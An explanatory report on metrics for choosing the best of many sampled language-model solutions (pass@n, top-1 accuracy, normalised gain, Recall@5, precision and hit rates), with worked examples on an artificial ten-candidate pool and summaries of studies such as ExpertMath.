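# Metrics for selecting the best of many sampled solutions: top-1 accuracy, Recall@5, pairwise AUC and human-versus-wrong win rates

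## What is being measured when the best of many solutions is selected?

A language model generates text by randomly sampling one piece at a time from probabilities it computes, so two attempts at the same problem can differ, and one may be right where the other is wrong. Best-of-n selection uses this variation by sampling n solutions, scoring each with a second program, and returning the one with the highest score. The second program is called the scorer, and the solutions to one problem form a candidate pool. Researchers use several metrics to measure how well a scorer selects, and two metrics can rank the same pair of scorers differently.

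Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues applied the procedure to grade-school arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model on those labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct. On each test problem, they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest predicted probability. This improved performance about as much as they would have expected from making the model thirty times larger.

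A scorer can be almost anything that outputs a number, including a test suite when the solutions are computer programs. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) ran every candidate program on a set of visible tests and kept the ones that passed. Because a pass-or-fail result leaves many candidates tied, they chose among the passing programs by the average log-probability that the generating model assigned to each program's text.

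Most subjects have no tests to run, so people often use a reward model, which is trained to output a quality score for a response. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output only a number, from generative ones, which write a critique and derive the number from it. Some reward models score a complete solution and others score every step. An LLM judge needs no special training, because it is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a grade, often a whole number from 1 to 10. Majority voting is also a way of scoring, with a candidate's score equal to the number of samples that reach the same final answer, but it requires answers short enough for a program to compare. The proof checker Lean is a nearly perfect scorer for formal proofs, but *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with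 Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) points out that not every mathematical proof can go through Lean.

### The generator's share and the scorer's share

Best-of-n succeeds only if the pool contains a correct solution and the scorer ranks a correct one first. A single success rate combines these two conditions, so it helps to measure them separately.

The generator's share starts from base accuracy, written π, which is the probability that one sampled candidate is correct. From it follows pass@n, the probability that at least one of n samples is correct. If the samples are independent, all n are wrong with probability (1 − π)ⁿ, and so

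pass@n = 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ.

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 0.65 and a pass@50 above 0.99 on that problem.

The formula applies to a single problem. Because problems differ in difficulty, using an average π gives a result that is much too high. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which calls pass@n "coverage", reports that the share of issues solved on the software benchmark SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. If the chance had been 15.9% for every issue, 250 samples would have solved practically all of them. The model's base accuracy on many of the issues must have been at or close to zero.

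Estimating pass@k from a finite set of samples needs some care too. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of k-sized subsets that contain no correct sample. With 3 correct samples out of 10, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.533. The tempting shortcut of putting the observed rate of 0.3 into the earlier formula gives 0.51, and it errs on the low side on average.

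The scorer's share is what happens next. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, write the success probability of best-of-n as a sum over the number k of correct candidates in the pool:

Sₙ = Σₖ C(n, k) πᵏ (1 − π)ⁿ⁻ᵏ Aₙ(k).

The terms before Aₙ(k) give the probability that exactly k of the n candidates are correct, which depends on the generator. Aₙ(k) is the probability that the scorer ranks a correct candidate first when k are correct. A perfect scorer has Aₙ(k) = 1 whenever k is at least 1, and the sum becomes pass@n. A scorer that picks at random has Aₙ(k) = k/n, and the sum reduces to π, so extra samples don't improve the success rate. With π = 0.1 and ten samples, the success rate ranges from 10% with a random scorer to 65% with a perfect one, and it can fall below 10% if the scorer tends to rank wrong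 solutions above correct ones.

More sampling does not always make up for a mediocre scorer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a 2026 paper on imperfect verifiers, considers a scorer that only accepts or rejects candidates, with the system returning a random accepted one. Suppose such a scorer accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and π is again 0.1. Correct candidates that pass then make up 9% of all samples, and so do wrong candidates that pass. An accepted candidate is therefore correct half the time, however many samples are drawn, so the success rate levels off at 50% while pass@n climbs towards 100%.

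Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between pass@n and the actual success rate the generation-verification gap. The gap can be large. Chen and colleagues tested a code model that solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample. Choosing among 100 samples by average log-probability raised this to 44.5%, while choosing with access to the unit tests raised it to 77.5%, so the log-probability rule achieved about a sixth of the possible gain. Majority voting also misses many correct solutions. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that for small open-weight models the best of four samples beat the majority answer by 6 points on grade-school arithmetic and by 18 on JEEBench, a harder set.

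A scorer can only select from the solutions in the pool, so its success rate cannot exceed pass@n. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, show that this limit holds without assuming independence. A better scorer brings the success rate closer to pass@n, but raising pass@n itself requires better candidates.

All these quantities require each candidate to be labeled correct or wrong. Labels aren't available in actual use, so evaluations hide them during selection. Tomihari and Ichikawa withheld reference answers and private tests until their method had selected a final answer, and Galanti and colleagues selected programs with one set of tests and judged them with another. Every metric for a scorer comes from problems with known answers. Applying the result to problems without known answers is an extrapolation, and it is risky when the new problems are much harder.

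### Why ranking and not calibration

A score can be good in two different ways. It has good discrimination if it puts cases in the right order, and good calibration if its values match observed frequencies. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, a paper on clinical prediction, illustrates calibration with patients whose predicted risk is 30%. If the model is well calibrated, 30% of them experience the event.

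Best-of-n selection needs only discrimination, because dividing every score in a pool by ten, or applying any other strictly increasing function, leaves the same candidate on top. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) states this invariance as a lemma and concludes that recalibrating a judge with such a function cannot improve its choices within a pool. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) omits calibration metrics because its results depend only on the order of the scores and the scores are not probabilities.

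Many reward models have no meaningful absolute scale. A common method trains the model on pairs of responses to give the preferred one a higher score. The training objective depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports the five metrics side by side, gives a different reason for leaving out calibration, namely that its labels are binary and do not grade quality. Such labels can be used to check whether a judge scored a correct solution higher than a wrong one, but not whether a solution deserved a 7 or a 6. But binary labels do not rule out calibration in general. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the usual calibration metrics work directly with a binary correctness check, provided that the score is a confidence. *Parallel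 Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses this approach for a scorer that outputs probabilities, and reports calibration error next to best-of-n accuracy. The obstacle in the mathematics study is the type of score, because a judge's 7 out of 10 is not a forecast that 70% of such solutions are correct.

Calibration matters when a system must decide whether to return its best candidate or abstain. This decision depends on that candidate's chance of being correct, which ranking the candidates doesn't provide.

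### The ExpertMath study

Son and colleagues wanted to compare scorers on mathematics for which checking a solution takes scarce expert time. Their problem set, ExpertMath, has 70 original problems by university mathematicians, in fields such as representation theory and algebraic geometry, and 122 variants. The mathematicians wrote at most two variants per problem, which should be straightforward for anyone who has understood the original. They also wrote a solution to every problem, some several pages long and others only brief sketches or pointers to known results.

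For each original problem, the researchers added nine solutions by language models, four correct and five wrong. Reviewers compared each final answer with the expert's and then read the derivation. This labeling is stricter than in the 2021 arithmetic study, where a solution with faulty reasoning counted as correct if its final answer happened to be right.

The researchers fixed the mix of correct and wrong solutions, so every pool contains a correct solution and the generator's ability doesn't affect the comparison. This isolates the scorers' performance, but it also makes the pools unlike those a model would produce unaided on a very hard problem, where one correct solution might sit among dozens of wrong ones. For 38 of the 70 original problems, no model in the study's initial difficulty test found a correct solution.

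The study proposes a scorer called Consequence-Based Utility (CBU). CBU gives a model the problem and one candidate solution in its prompt, then asks the model to solve a variant with a known answer. The candidate's score is the share of the model's answers that are correct, averaged over variants and repeated runs.

One of the published problems is to find a number attached to a symmetry group of type D₈. The correct answer is 11,504, but one candidate solution gives 170 because it confuses two things that should be counted separately. A variant of the problem uses type E₇ instead. A model that follows the wrong candidate's method is likely to get the variant wrong too, whereas the correct method also works there. CBU thus relies on known answers to the variants, but not on the answer to the original problem. It gives little information about which candidate is correct when the variants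 are so easy that the model solves them whatever the prompt contains, or so hard that it never solves them.

The researchers used the same four open-weight models for CBU and as LLM judges, which graded candidates from 1 to 10. They also tested two generative reward models and two plain reward models. They ran the judges, generative reward models and CBU 64 times per candidate and averaged the results, so that CBU would not win just by using more computation. They ran the plain reward models only once per candidate because those models are deterministic.

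The five metrics, for a single problem, are these:

- Top-1 accuracy (Acc@1) is 1 if the highest-scored candidate is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- Recall@5 is the fraction of the correct candidates that rank in the top five.
- Pairwise AUC is the fraction of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct candidate scores higher, with a tie counting as half.
- HumanWin is 1 if the human-written solution scores above the mean of the wrong candidates, one half if equal, and otherwise 0.
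- MeanWin makes the same comparison with the mean score of all correct candidates.

The study averages each metric over problems and reports it as a percentage. Top-1 accuracy, Recall@5 and pairwise AUC depend only on the order of the scores. HumanWin and MeanWin compare a score or a mean with another mean, so they also depend on the distances between scores, and a transformation that preserves the order can change the result.

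### Ten candidates and three scorers

The metrics are easy to work out by hand on a small artificial pool with the same make-up as an ExpertMath pool. H is the human-written solution and is correct. C1 to C4 are correct solutions by a model, and W1 to W5 are wrong ones. Three imaginary scorers each grade all ten solutions from 1 to 10.

| Candidate | Label | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
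| H | correct (human) | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| C1 | correct | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| C2 | correct | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| C3 | correct | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| C4 | correct | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| W1 | wrong | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| W2 | wrong | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| W3 | wrong | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| W4 | wrong | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| W5 | wrong | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Scorer A's only mistake is ranking a wrong solution first. Scorer B ranks a correct solution first but puts all five wrong solutions ahead of the remaining correct ones. Scorer C gives full marks to seven candidates, three of them wrong, so best-of-n needs another rule to pick a winner. Real judges come close to this last pattern. Son and colleagues found that the grades from their largest Qwen judge clustered near 10.

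## How often is the top-ranked solution correct?

Top-1 accuracy (Acc@1) measures the outcome of best-of-n directly. On the artificial pool, scorer A gets 0 because it ranks W1 first, and scorer B gets 1 because it ranks C1 first. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this metric the success rate, and *CLUE* (2025), which judges solutions from a language model's internal activations, calls it top@1.

Top-1 accuracy depends only on which candidate scores highest. Reordering the nine candidates below first place changes neither result, so scorer A gets no credit for ordering those nine perfectly, and scorer B gets no penalty for ordering them as badly as possible. This suits a user who will see only the returned solution, but it is a coarse way to study the scorer because it reduces ten scores to a single yes or no.

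### Chance and ceiling

Acc@1 is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level and the ceiling. The chance level is the accuracy expected from a random pick, which is the share of correct candidates in each pool, averaged over all problems. The ceiling is pass@n. *CLUE* reports both alongside its own result, as mean@64 and pass@64.

The accuracy of a random pick can be high. *GRACE* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about data tables by running several agents in parallel and selecting one of their answers. When a correct answer was available, the selector chose one in 86.3% of cases. But most of the candidate answers were correct, so a random pick would have achieved 62.9%.

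On ExpertMath the ceiling is 100%, since every pool contains correct solutions. The chance level depends on whether the human solution is ranked along with the nine model solutions, which Son and colleagues do not say. If it is, chance is 5/10, or 50%. If not, it is 4/9, or 44.4%. The heading of their results refers to ranking LLM solutions, which suggests nine candidates, but their worked example includes the expert's solution in the pool.

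The chance rate matters when judging a scorer with middling accuracy. One of the generative reward models, built on Llama 3.3, had an Acc@1 of 43.5%, which is about as accurate as a random pick if chance is 44.4%, but clearly worse if chance is 50%.

Chance levels also complicate comparisons between datasets. Son and colleagues ran the smaller GPT-OSS model as an LLM judge on two further kinds of problem. Its Acc@1 was 93.5% on contest problems and about 43% to 45% on two sets of graduate-level problems. Some of the drop may come from the solution pools rather than from the judge being worse at advanced mathematics. Models solve contest problems more often, so a random pick from those pools is probably correct more often.

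A higher ceiling does not guarantee a higher Acc@1 either. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) applied best-of-n to generated images, with a vision-language model as the scorer. The image generator's guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. On 87 development prompts, a scale of 2.5 gave a pass@32 of 78.2%, against 75.9% for a scale of 7. When the scorer chose among 16 images, Acc@1 was 54.8% at the lower scale and 57.5% at the higher one, so choosing the scale by pass@32 would have led to the worse setting for this scorer.

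### The share of the possible gain

One way to build both reference points into the result is to divide the gain over a random pick by the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = (scorer − random) / (oracle − random).

The oracle is a perfect scorer, so its accuracy equals the ceiling. A value of 0 means that the scorer does no better than chance, and 1 means that it finds a correct candidate whenever there is one. Negative values are possible. For ExpertMath, the two possible chance levels give these results:

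| Scorer on ExpertMath | Acc@1 | Gain if chance is 50% | Gain if chance is 44.4% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CBU, GPT-OSS-120B | 76.3% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| LLM judge, GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Generative reward model, Llama 3.3 | 43.5% | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Reward model, AceMath-72B | 8.2% | −0.84 | −0.65 |

The scorers rank in the same order under both assumptions, but how much they achieve differs. Even the best scorer provides only a little more than half of the improvement that perfect selection would.

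The last row is odd. Son and colleagues say the plain reward models' weak results are to be expected because these models had only 1/64 of the computation. Less computation could explain a result near chance, but a scorer that is right 8% of the time is systematically scoring wrong solutions higher. One possible cause is length, since the researchers had to extend the reward models to accept longer texts than they normally handle.

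The formula also separates two possible causes of a small gain over a random pick, a poor scorer and a pool that offers little to gain. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026), a study of robots that choose among candidate actions, writes this gain as "candidate opportunity" minus "selection loss". The opportunity is the oracle's result minus the random one, and the loss is the oracle's result minus the scorer's. Dividing the gain by the opportunity gives the normalised gain, which is 1 minus the fraction of the opportunity that the scorer loses.

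*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* calls the same quantity recovery and applies it to graded quality. On 5,000 chat prompts with four responses each, the judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Its recovery was 21.0%. Normalising the 31.6% in the same way gives only about 9%. Recovery is higher because it gives partial credit for choosing a good response that isn't the best one. When responses are labelled only correct or wrong, there is no partial credit and the two calculations agree.

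Not every paper sets the zero point at the accuracy of a random pick. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ten judges on pools of ten responses. One response in each pool came from greedy decoding, in which the generator always takes the most probable next piece of text. They set zero at the accuracy of that response because anyone can use it without a judge. On their scale, a random pick scores −0.193, the best judge scores 0.177, and a small judge, Prometheus-2 7B, scores −0.107. Prometheus-2 7B therefore selects better than chance, but using the greedy response would be more accurate. Moving the zero point to the random pick would raise the best judge's score to roughly 0.31. Both scores are valid, but a normalised gain can't be interpreted unless the paper states its baseline.

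### Counting only mixed pools

Every scorer gets 1 on a pool where all candidates are correct and 0 on a pool where all are wrong, so these pools can't distinguish between scorers. Some researchers therefore count only mixed pools, which contain at least one correct and one wrong candidate. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, does so because the other pools "would only dilute the comparison". ExpertMath has mixed pools by design. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) applies a related rule to a selector's training data, where each pool must contain at least one correct candidate and at most half can be correct.

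The convention changes Acc@1 but leaves the normalised gain alone. Suppose that a share u of all pools is entirely correct and a share w is mixed, and that on the mixed pools the scorer's accuracy is a and the chance level is r. Over all pools, the scorer then has an accuracy of u + wa, a random pick has u + wr, and the oracle has u + w. The normalised gain is

(wa − wr) / (w − wr) = (a − r) / (1 − r),

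which is what one gets from the mixed pools alone. This holds when one averages the accuracies first and divides afterwards. Averaging a separate ratio for each problem gives a different number, and on pools that are not mixed the ratio is 0/0.

Differences between scorers are multiplied by w when the uninformative pools are included. Korman had mixed pools for 472 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school arithmetic problems, so a lead of one percentage point on those 472 corresponds to about 0.36 points on the full test set. Results on the mixed pools show how well a scorer selects, but deciding whether to pay for it requires the figure for all problems.

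### Estimating best-of-n from a larger pool

Acc@1 describes selection from one particular pool of one size. N scored candidates per problem are enough to calculate the expected accuracy of best-of-n for every n up to N.

Sort the N candidates by score, assume for now that no two scores are equal, and let yᵢ be 1 if the candidate at rank i is correct and 0 otherwise. Now draw n of the N at random. Best-of-n returns the candidate at rank i exactly when the draw includes it and includes none of the i − 1 candidates above it. The other n − 1 members of the draw must then come from the N − i candidates below. There are C(N − i, n − 1) such draws out of C(N, n), so the expected accuracy is

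Σᵢ yᵢ · C(N − i, n − 1) / C(N, n).

When n = 1, every rank has weight 1/N and the sum is the chance level. When n = N, all the weight is on the first rank and the sum is the Acc@1 of the full pool. Values of n in between give the Acc@1 of smaller pools. With a perfect scorer, the formula reduces to the estimator of pass@n given earlier.

The artificial pool has N = 10, so for n = 2 the weights from first rank to last are 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, each divided by 45. Scorer A has its correct candidates at ranks 2 to 6, which gives (8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4)/45 = 30/45, or 0.67. Scorer B has them at rank 1 and ranks 7 to 10, which gives (9 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/45 = 15/45, or 0.33. Scorer A is therefore ahead at n = 2, the reverse of their order at n = 10.

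| Candidates drawn (n) | Scorer A | Scorer B | Ceiling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Scorer A fails whenever the draw contains W1, which happens with probability n/10, so a single badly overrated wrong solution does little harm in small draws but makes most large ones fail. Scorer B succeeds whenever the draw contains C1 and usually fails otherwise, so it does better in large draws. Results in small draws therefore depend on the order of the whole pool, while results in large draws depend on the order at the very top. At n = 2, only the order within pairs matters, which is why pairwise AUC is related to best-of-2.

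*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) derives the formula as an extension of the pass@k estimator, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the same idea to average a quality score instead of a correct-or-wrong label. Bhatnagar adapts it to tied scores and points out that the resulting curves contain no resampling noise. They still contain noise from the original sample, because at n = N there is only one draw per problem.

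In real tests, accuracy can also fall as the pool grows, though less sharply than scorer A's. On 140 of Bhatnagar's test prompts, accuracy peaked at 20 images and was 0.6 points lower at 32. Larger pools contain more of the images that fool the scorer.

Some studies approximate the curve by drawing random subsets. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) does this for 29 problems with 16 proofs each, explaining that evaluating every subset would take too much computation. For a scorer that grades each proof separately, the formula avoids that computation because it needs only one sort per problem. The study also tests selectors that compare proofs with one another. Drawing subsets makes sense for those, because the winner may depend on which other proofs are in the subset, and a single ranking can't capture that.

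### A scorer made worse on purpose

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested how best-of-32 accuracy depends on the quality of the scorer. A language model with one billion parameters generated 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K problems. Hou started with a program that compares each answer with the reference answer, then reversed its verdicts at random with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%, using the same 16,384 answers each time. A random pick is correct with probability 0.209, and a perfect scorer would reach 0.772.

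| Scorer | Best-of-32 | Normalised gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | 0.772 | 1.00 |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 | 0.57 |
| 30% reversed | 0.287 | 0.14 |
| 50% reversed | 0.211 | 0.00 |
| Checks the answer's format only | 0.213 | 0.01 |

A scorer whose verdicts are right 90% of the time loses 43% of the possible gain. As with the accept-or-reject scorer described earlier, the wrong answers it accepts can outnumber the correct ones when correct answers are rare. A small error rate therefore does the most damage on the problems where selection could help most. If only one of the 32 answers is correct, best-of-32 succeeds about 27% of the time, compared with about 90% when 16 are correct.

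Majority voting reached an Acc@1 of 0.455 on these answers, below the scorer with 10% of its verdicts reversed but well above the one with 30% reversed. Accuracy on single answers is a poor guide to Acc@1, since the scorer with 30% reversed is still right on 70% of them.

The format check fails in a different way. It correctly identifies which answers have the right format, but nearly all of the model's answers do, and most of those are wrong.

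Hou also used the degraded scorers as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from the scores of its own answers. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that the exact scorer produced. Training averages over many verdicts, so random errors largely cancel. Best-of-n keeps only the top-scored candidate, so one error in a wrong candidate's favor can decide the result. A scorer with a low Acc@1 may therefore still be useful as a training signal.

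Unlike random reversals, real scorers' errors tend to repeat. For example, a scorer may keep overrating wrong solutions that are well written, and averaging does not remove errors of this kind.

### When correct answers are in the minority

An overall Acc@1 also doesn't always show in which pools a scorer is useful. Korman trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on GSM8K and on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a given value. Korman then trained a second model to reconstruct the first model's reasoning from the problem and its answer. This inverse model can serve as a scorer. The score is the average log-probability that it assigns, given the problem and a candidate answer, to the reasoning that led to that answer. If the reasoning looks unlikely given the answer, the answer is probably wrong.

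Korman compared the inverse model with majority voting and a random pick, using 32 candidates per problem and counting only mixed pools. The comparison also separates pools where correct candidates are a minority from those where they are a majority. All figures are selection accuracies in per cent.

| Pools | Number | Inverse model | Majority vote | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Countdown, all mixed | 3,483 | 96.9 | 75.3 | 56.1 |
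| Countdown, correct minority | 1,387 | 92.9 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| Countdown, correct majority | 2,096 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 81.6 |
| GSM8K, all mixed | 472 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| GSM8K, correct minority | 141 | 38.3 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
| GSM8K, correct majority | 331 | 92.7 | 99.7 | 84.8 |

The inverse model and the majority vote score almost the same overall on GSM8K. The inverse model scores 19 points higher on problems where correct answers are rare and 7 points lower where they are common, but the second group is more than twice as large. The overall comparison therefore depends on the mix of problems, and a harder dataset would favour the inverse model.

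Korman writes that majority voting is at or below random "by construction" when correct answers are in the minority. That doesn't hold on Countdown, where voting reaches 38.8% against 19.6% for a random pick. Voting returns the most common answer, which doesn't need a majority, so a correct answer with a 30% share can still win if the wrong answers are scattered over many different expressions.

Countdown also suits this scorer unusually well, because its answer is a whole expression that reveals much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a GSM8K answer is just a number. The normalised gain is 0.93 on Countdown and 0.35 on GSM8K. The GSM8K figure is probably the better guide to how the method would perform on problems with short answers.

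### Selecting or solving

A scorer can find the correct candidate by examining the candidates, or by solving the problem itself and choosing the candidate that matches its answer. Acc@1 does not distinguish these two methods. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tries to, using multiple-choice questions about long videos. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, processed each video and produced eight reasoned answers. A second model then received the same video and the candidate answers, and picked one.

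On the 1,837 questions in the Video-Holmes benchmark, a random pick from the eight answers was correct 55.6% of the time and the majority vote 58.9%. The ceiling was 78.8%. The best selector, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0%, a normalised gain of about 0.28 over the random pick.

The study relies mainly on a control run in which the second model answers the same questions without seeing any candidates. The Selection Increment is the model's accuracy when selecting minus its accuracy when answering alone. Phi-3.5-Vision, a weak model, answered 32.5% of the questions correctly alone and 51.8% when it could select, an increment of 19.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had an increment of only 7.9 points, because it already answered 54.1% correctly alone. Despite its larger increment, Phi-3.5-Vision was less accurate when selecting than the majority vote or even a random pick from the pool.

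The opposite happened on another benchmark, TempCompass. Muse Spark 1.1, a strong model, selected a correct answer 87.2% of the time, 7.9 points above the majority vote. But it scored about one point higher when it answered without seeing the candidates, so generating the eight candidates was a waste.

A selector may also return an answer that none of the candidates gave. The study compares three rules for scoring such cases:

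- The Solver rule counts any correct answer, and the study describes it as the default in earlier work.
- The Selector rule counts a correct answer only if it was among the candidates.
- The Snap rule replaces an outside answer with the nearest candidate.

Under the Solver rule, pass@n is no longer a ceiling, since a model can answer a question correctly even when the pool has no correct answer. Switching to the Selector rule lowered the two strongest models' results by 3.9 and 4.3 points on TempCompass, but by at most 0.1 points on VRBench, where the majority vote was already right 91% of the time. On Video-Holmes, the switch cut GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the majority vote from 3.1 points to 1.8, too small a lead for the study to claim as an improvement.

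A scorer that only attaches a number to each candidate can't return an outside answer, so these rules make no difference to it. But it can still solve the problem itself, and the ExpertMath judges were prompted to form a reference solution before grading. Son and colleagues found that the gap between a judge's average scores for correct and wrong solutions shrank sharply on problems that the underlying model could rarely solve, while CBU's gap shrank much less. We would expect this if the judges' grades depended partly on solving the problem. It also means that a judge's Acc@1 on problems it can solve probably overstates how well it would select solutions to problems it can't.

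## How many of the correct solutions reach the top five?

Scorer A ranks four correct solutions directly below W1, and top-1 accuracy counts none of them. Recall@5 does. If C is the set of correct candidates in the pool and |C| is their number,

Recall@5 = (correct candidates in the top five) / |C|.

Scorer A's top five are W1 and C1 to C4, so its Recall@5 is 4/5, or 0.8. Scorer B's top five are C1 and W1 to W4, so its Recall@5 is 1/5, or 0.2. Top-1 accuracy ranked the two scorers in the opposite order. For scorer C, the cutoff falls inside a group of seven tied candidates, so its Recall@5 depends on the tie-breaking rule.

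Recall@5 does not depend on the order within the top five. Moving W1 from first place to fifth would leave scorer A's recall at 0.8, although best-of-n would then return a correct solution.

### The highest possible value and the chance level

The top five can hold at most five correct candidates, so Recall@5 cannot exceed min(5, |C|)/|C|, where C is the set of correct candidates. This limit is 1 for pools with up to five correct candidates and falls as the number rises above five. If 20 of 100 candidates are correct, a perfect ranking scores only 5/20, or 0.25. *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search systems, describes the same problem for a query with 500 relevant documents, where recall in the top 100 cannot exceed 0.2. It uses capped recall, which divides the number of correct results in the top k by min(k, |C|), so a perfect ranking always scores 1.

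A random ranking of n candidates puts each one in the top five with probability 5/n. On average, 5|C|/n of the |C| correct candidates land there, so the expected Recall@5 is 5/n. This chance level depends only on the size of the pool, whereas chance top-1 accuracy depends on the share of correct candidates. Chance Recall@5 is 0.05 for a pool of 100 and 0.5 for a pool of ten, so scorer B's 0.2 on a pool of ten is well below chance.

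For ExpertMath, chance Recall@5 is 50% if the pools contain ten candidates and 55.6% if they contain nine because the human solution is left out. Son and colleagues report a Recall@5 of 55.4% for the generative reward model built on Llama 3.3. With ten candidates, this model would be above chance on Recall@5 but below it on top-1 accuracy. With nine, it would be within one percentage point of chance on both. Its pairwise AUC of 49.6% is also close to chance, which is 50%. The simplest explanation is that the researchers ranked nine candidates and that this model's scores were almost unrelated to correctness. If so, CBU with GPT-OSS-120B, at 83.0%, achieves about 0.62 of the possible gain over a random ranking.

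### Recall, precision and hits

Precision@5 divides the same count by 5 instead of |C|, which gives the share of the top five that is correct. Hit@5 is 1 if the top five contain at least one correct candidate and 0 otherwise. The table compares the three metrics on four rankings.

| Ranking | Correct in pool | Correct in top five | Recall@5 | Precision@5 | Hit@5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scorer A | 5 of 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
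| Scorer B | 5 of 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A larger pool | 20 of 100 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| One correct candidate, ranked third | 1 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

With exactly five correct candidates, recall and precision are equal because both divide by five. A wrong solution then takes the place of each correct one missing from the top five, as W1 does for H under scorer A. With a single correct candidate, Recall@5 is either 0 or 1 and equals hit@5. *Generative Query Expansion with Multilingual LLMs for Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval* (2025) omits hit@k for a search dataset with one relevant passage per query because it would duplicate recall.

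Scorer B and the ranking of the larger pool both have a Recall@5 of 0.2, but Scorer B's top five contains one correct solution and the larger pool's contains four. A low Recall@5 can result from a bad ranking or from a large number of correct candidates.

Hit@5 is almost useless on a pool like the artificial one. It is 0 only if all five wrong solutions fill the top five places, which happens in one out of 252 random rankings, so a scorer that knows nothing has an expected hit@5 of 0.996. In general, the chance level of hit@k for a pool of n with c correct candidates is

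1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

the same formula as the estimator of pass@k, because the top k of a random ranking is a random subset of size k.

### One name for several metrics

"Pass@k" usually means the probability that k random samples from a generator include a correct one. Some papers also use the name for hit@k, which measures whether the top k solutions in a ranking include a correct one and so depends on the scorer as well as the generator. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both meanings in one table, averaging over random subsets for plain language models and taking the highest-ranked programs for scorers. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses "Pass@k" for selecting k answers from a larger number of samples. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) calls hit@k "pass@rank-k", which makes the ranking explicit.

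The terms "recall" and "hit rate" are also used inconsistently, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. *SeedER* (2026), a paper on searching knowledge graphs, gives Hit@k and Recall@k the same separate definitions as this report. But *Improving IR-based Bug Localization with Semantics-Driven Query Reduction* (2025) uses both "HIT@K" and "Recall@Top-K" to mean finding at least one relevant item. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) found three meanings of "HitRate" in a single work. The work's text described checking whether the list contained one hidden item, the definition it cited was recall, and its code computed the average number of correct items, which produced hit rates above 1. Even Son and colleagues call Recall@5 a "top-5 hit rate" when they discuss one result.

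### What the shortlist is for

If an expert, or a slower and stricter program, checks the top k and always recognises a correct solution, one correct entry is enough and the success rate is hit@k. If this second check is no better than a random pick from the shortlist, the success rate is precision@k. These two extremes are 100% and 20% for scorer B's top five, and 100% and 80% for scorer A's, so A's shortlist is much safer when the second check is unreliable.

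*Gotta catch 'em all! Towards File Localisation from Issues at Large* (2025) ranks the source files that a reported software issue might affect. It relies mainly on measures such as hit@k and precision@k for a similar reason. Once a few correct files are known, other techniques can find the rest.

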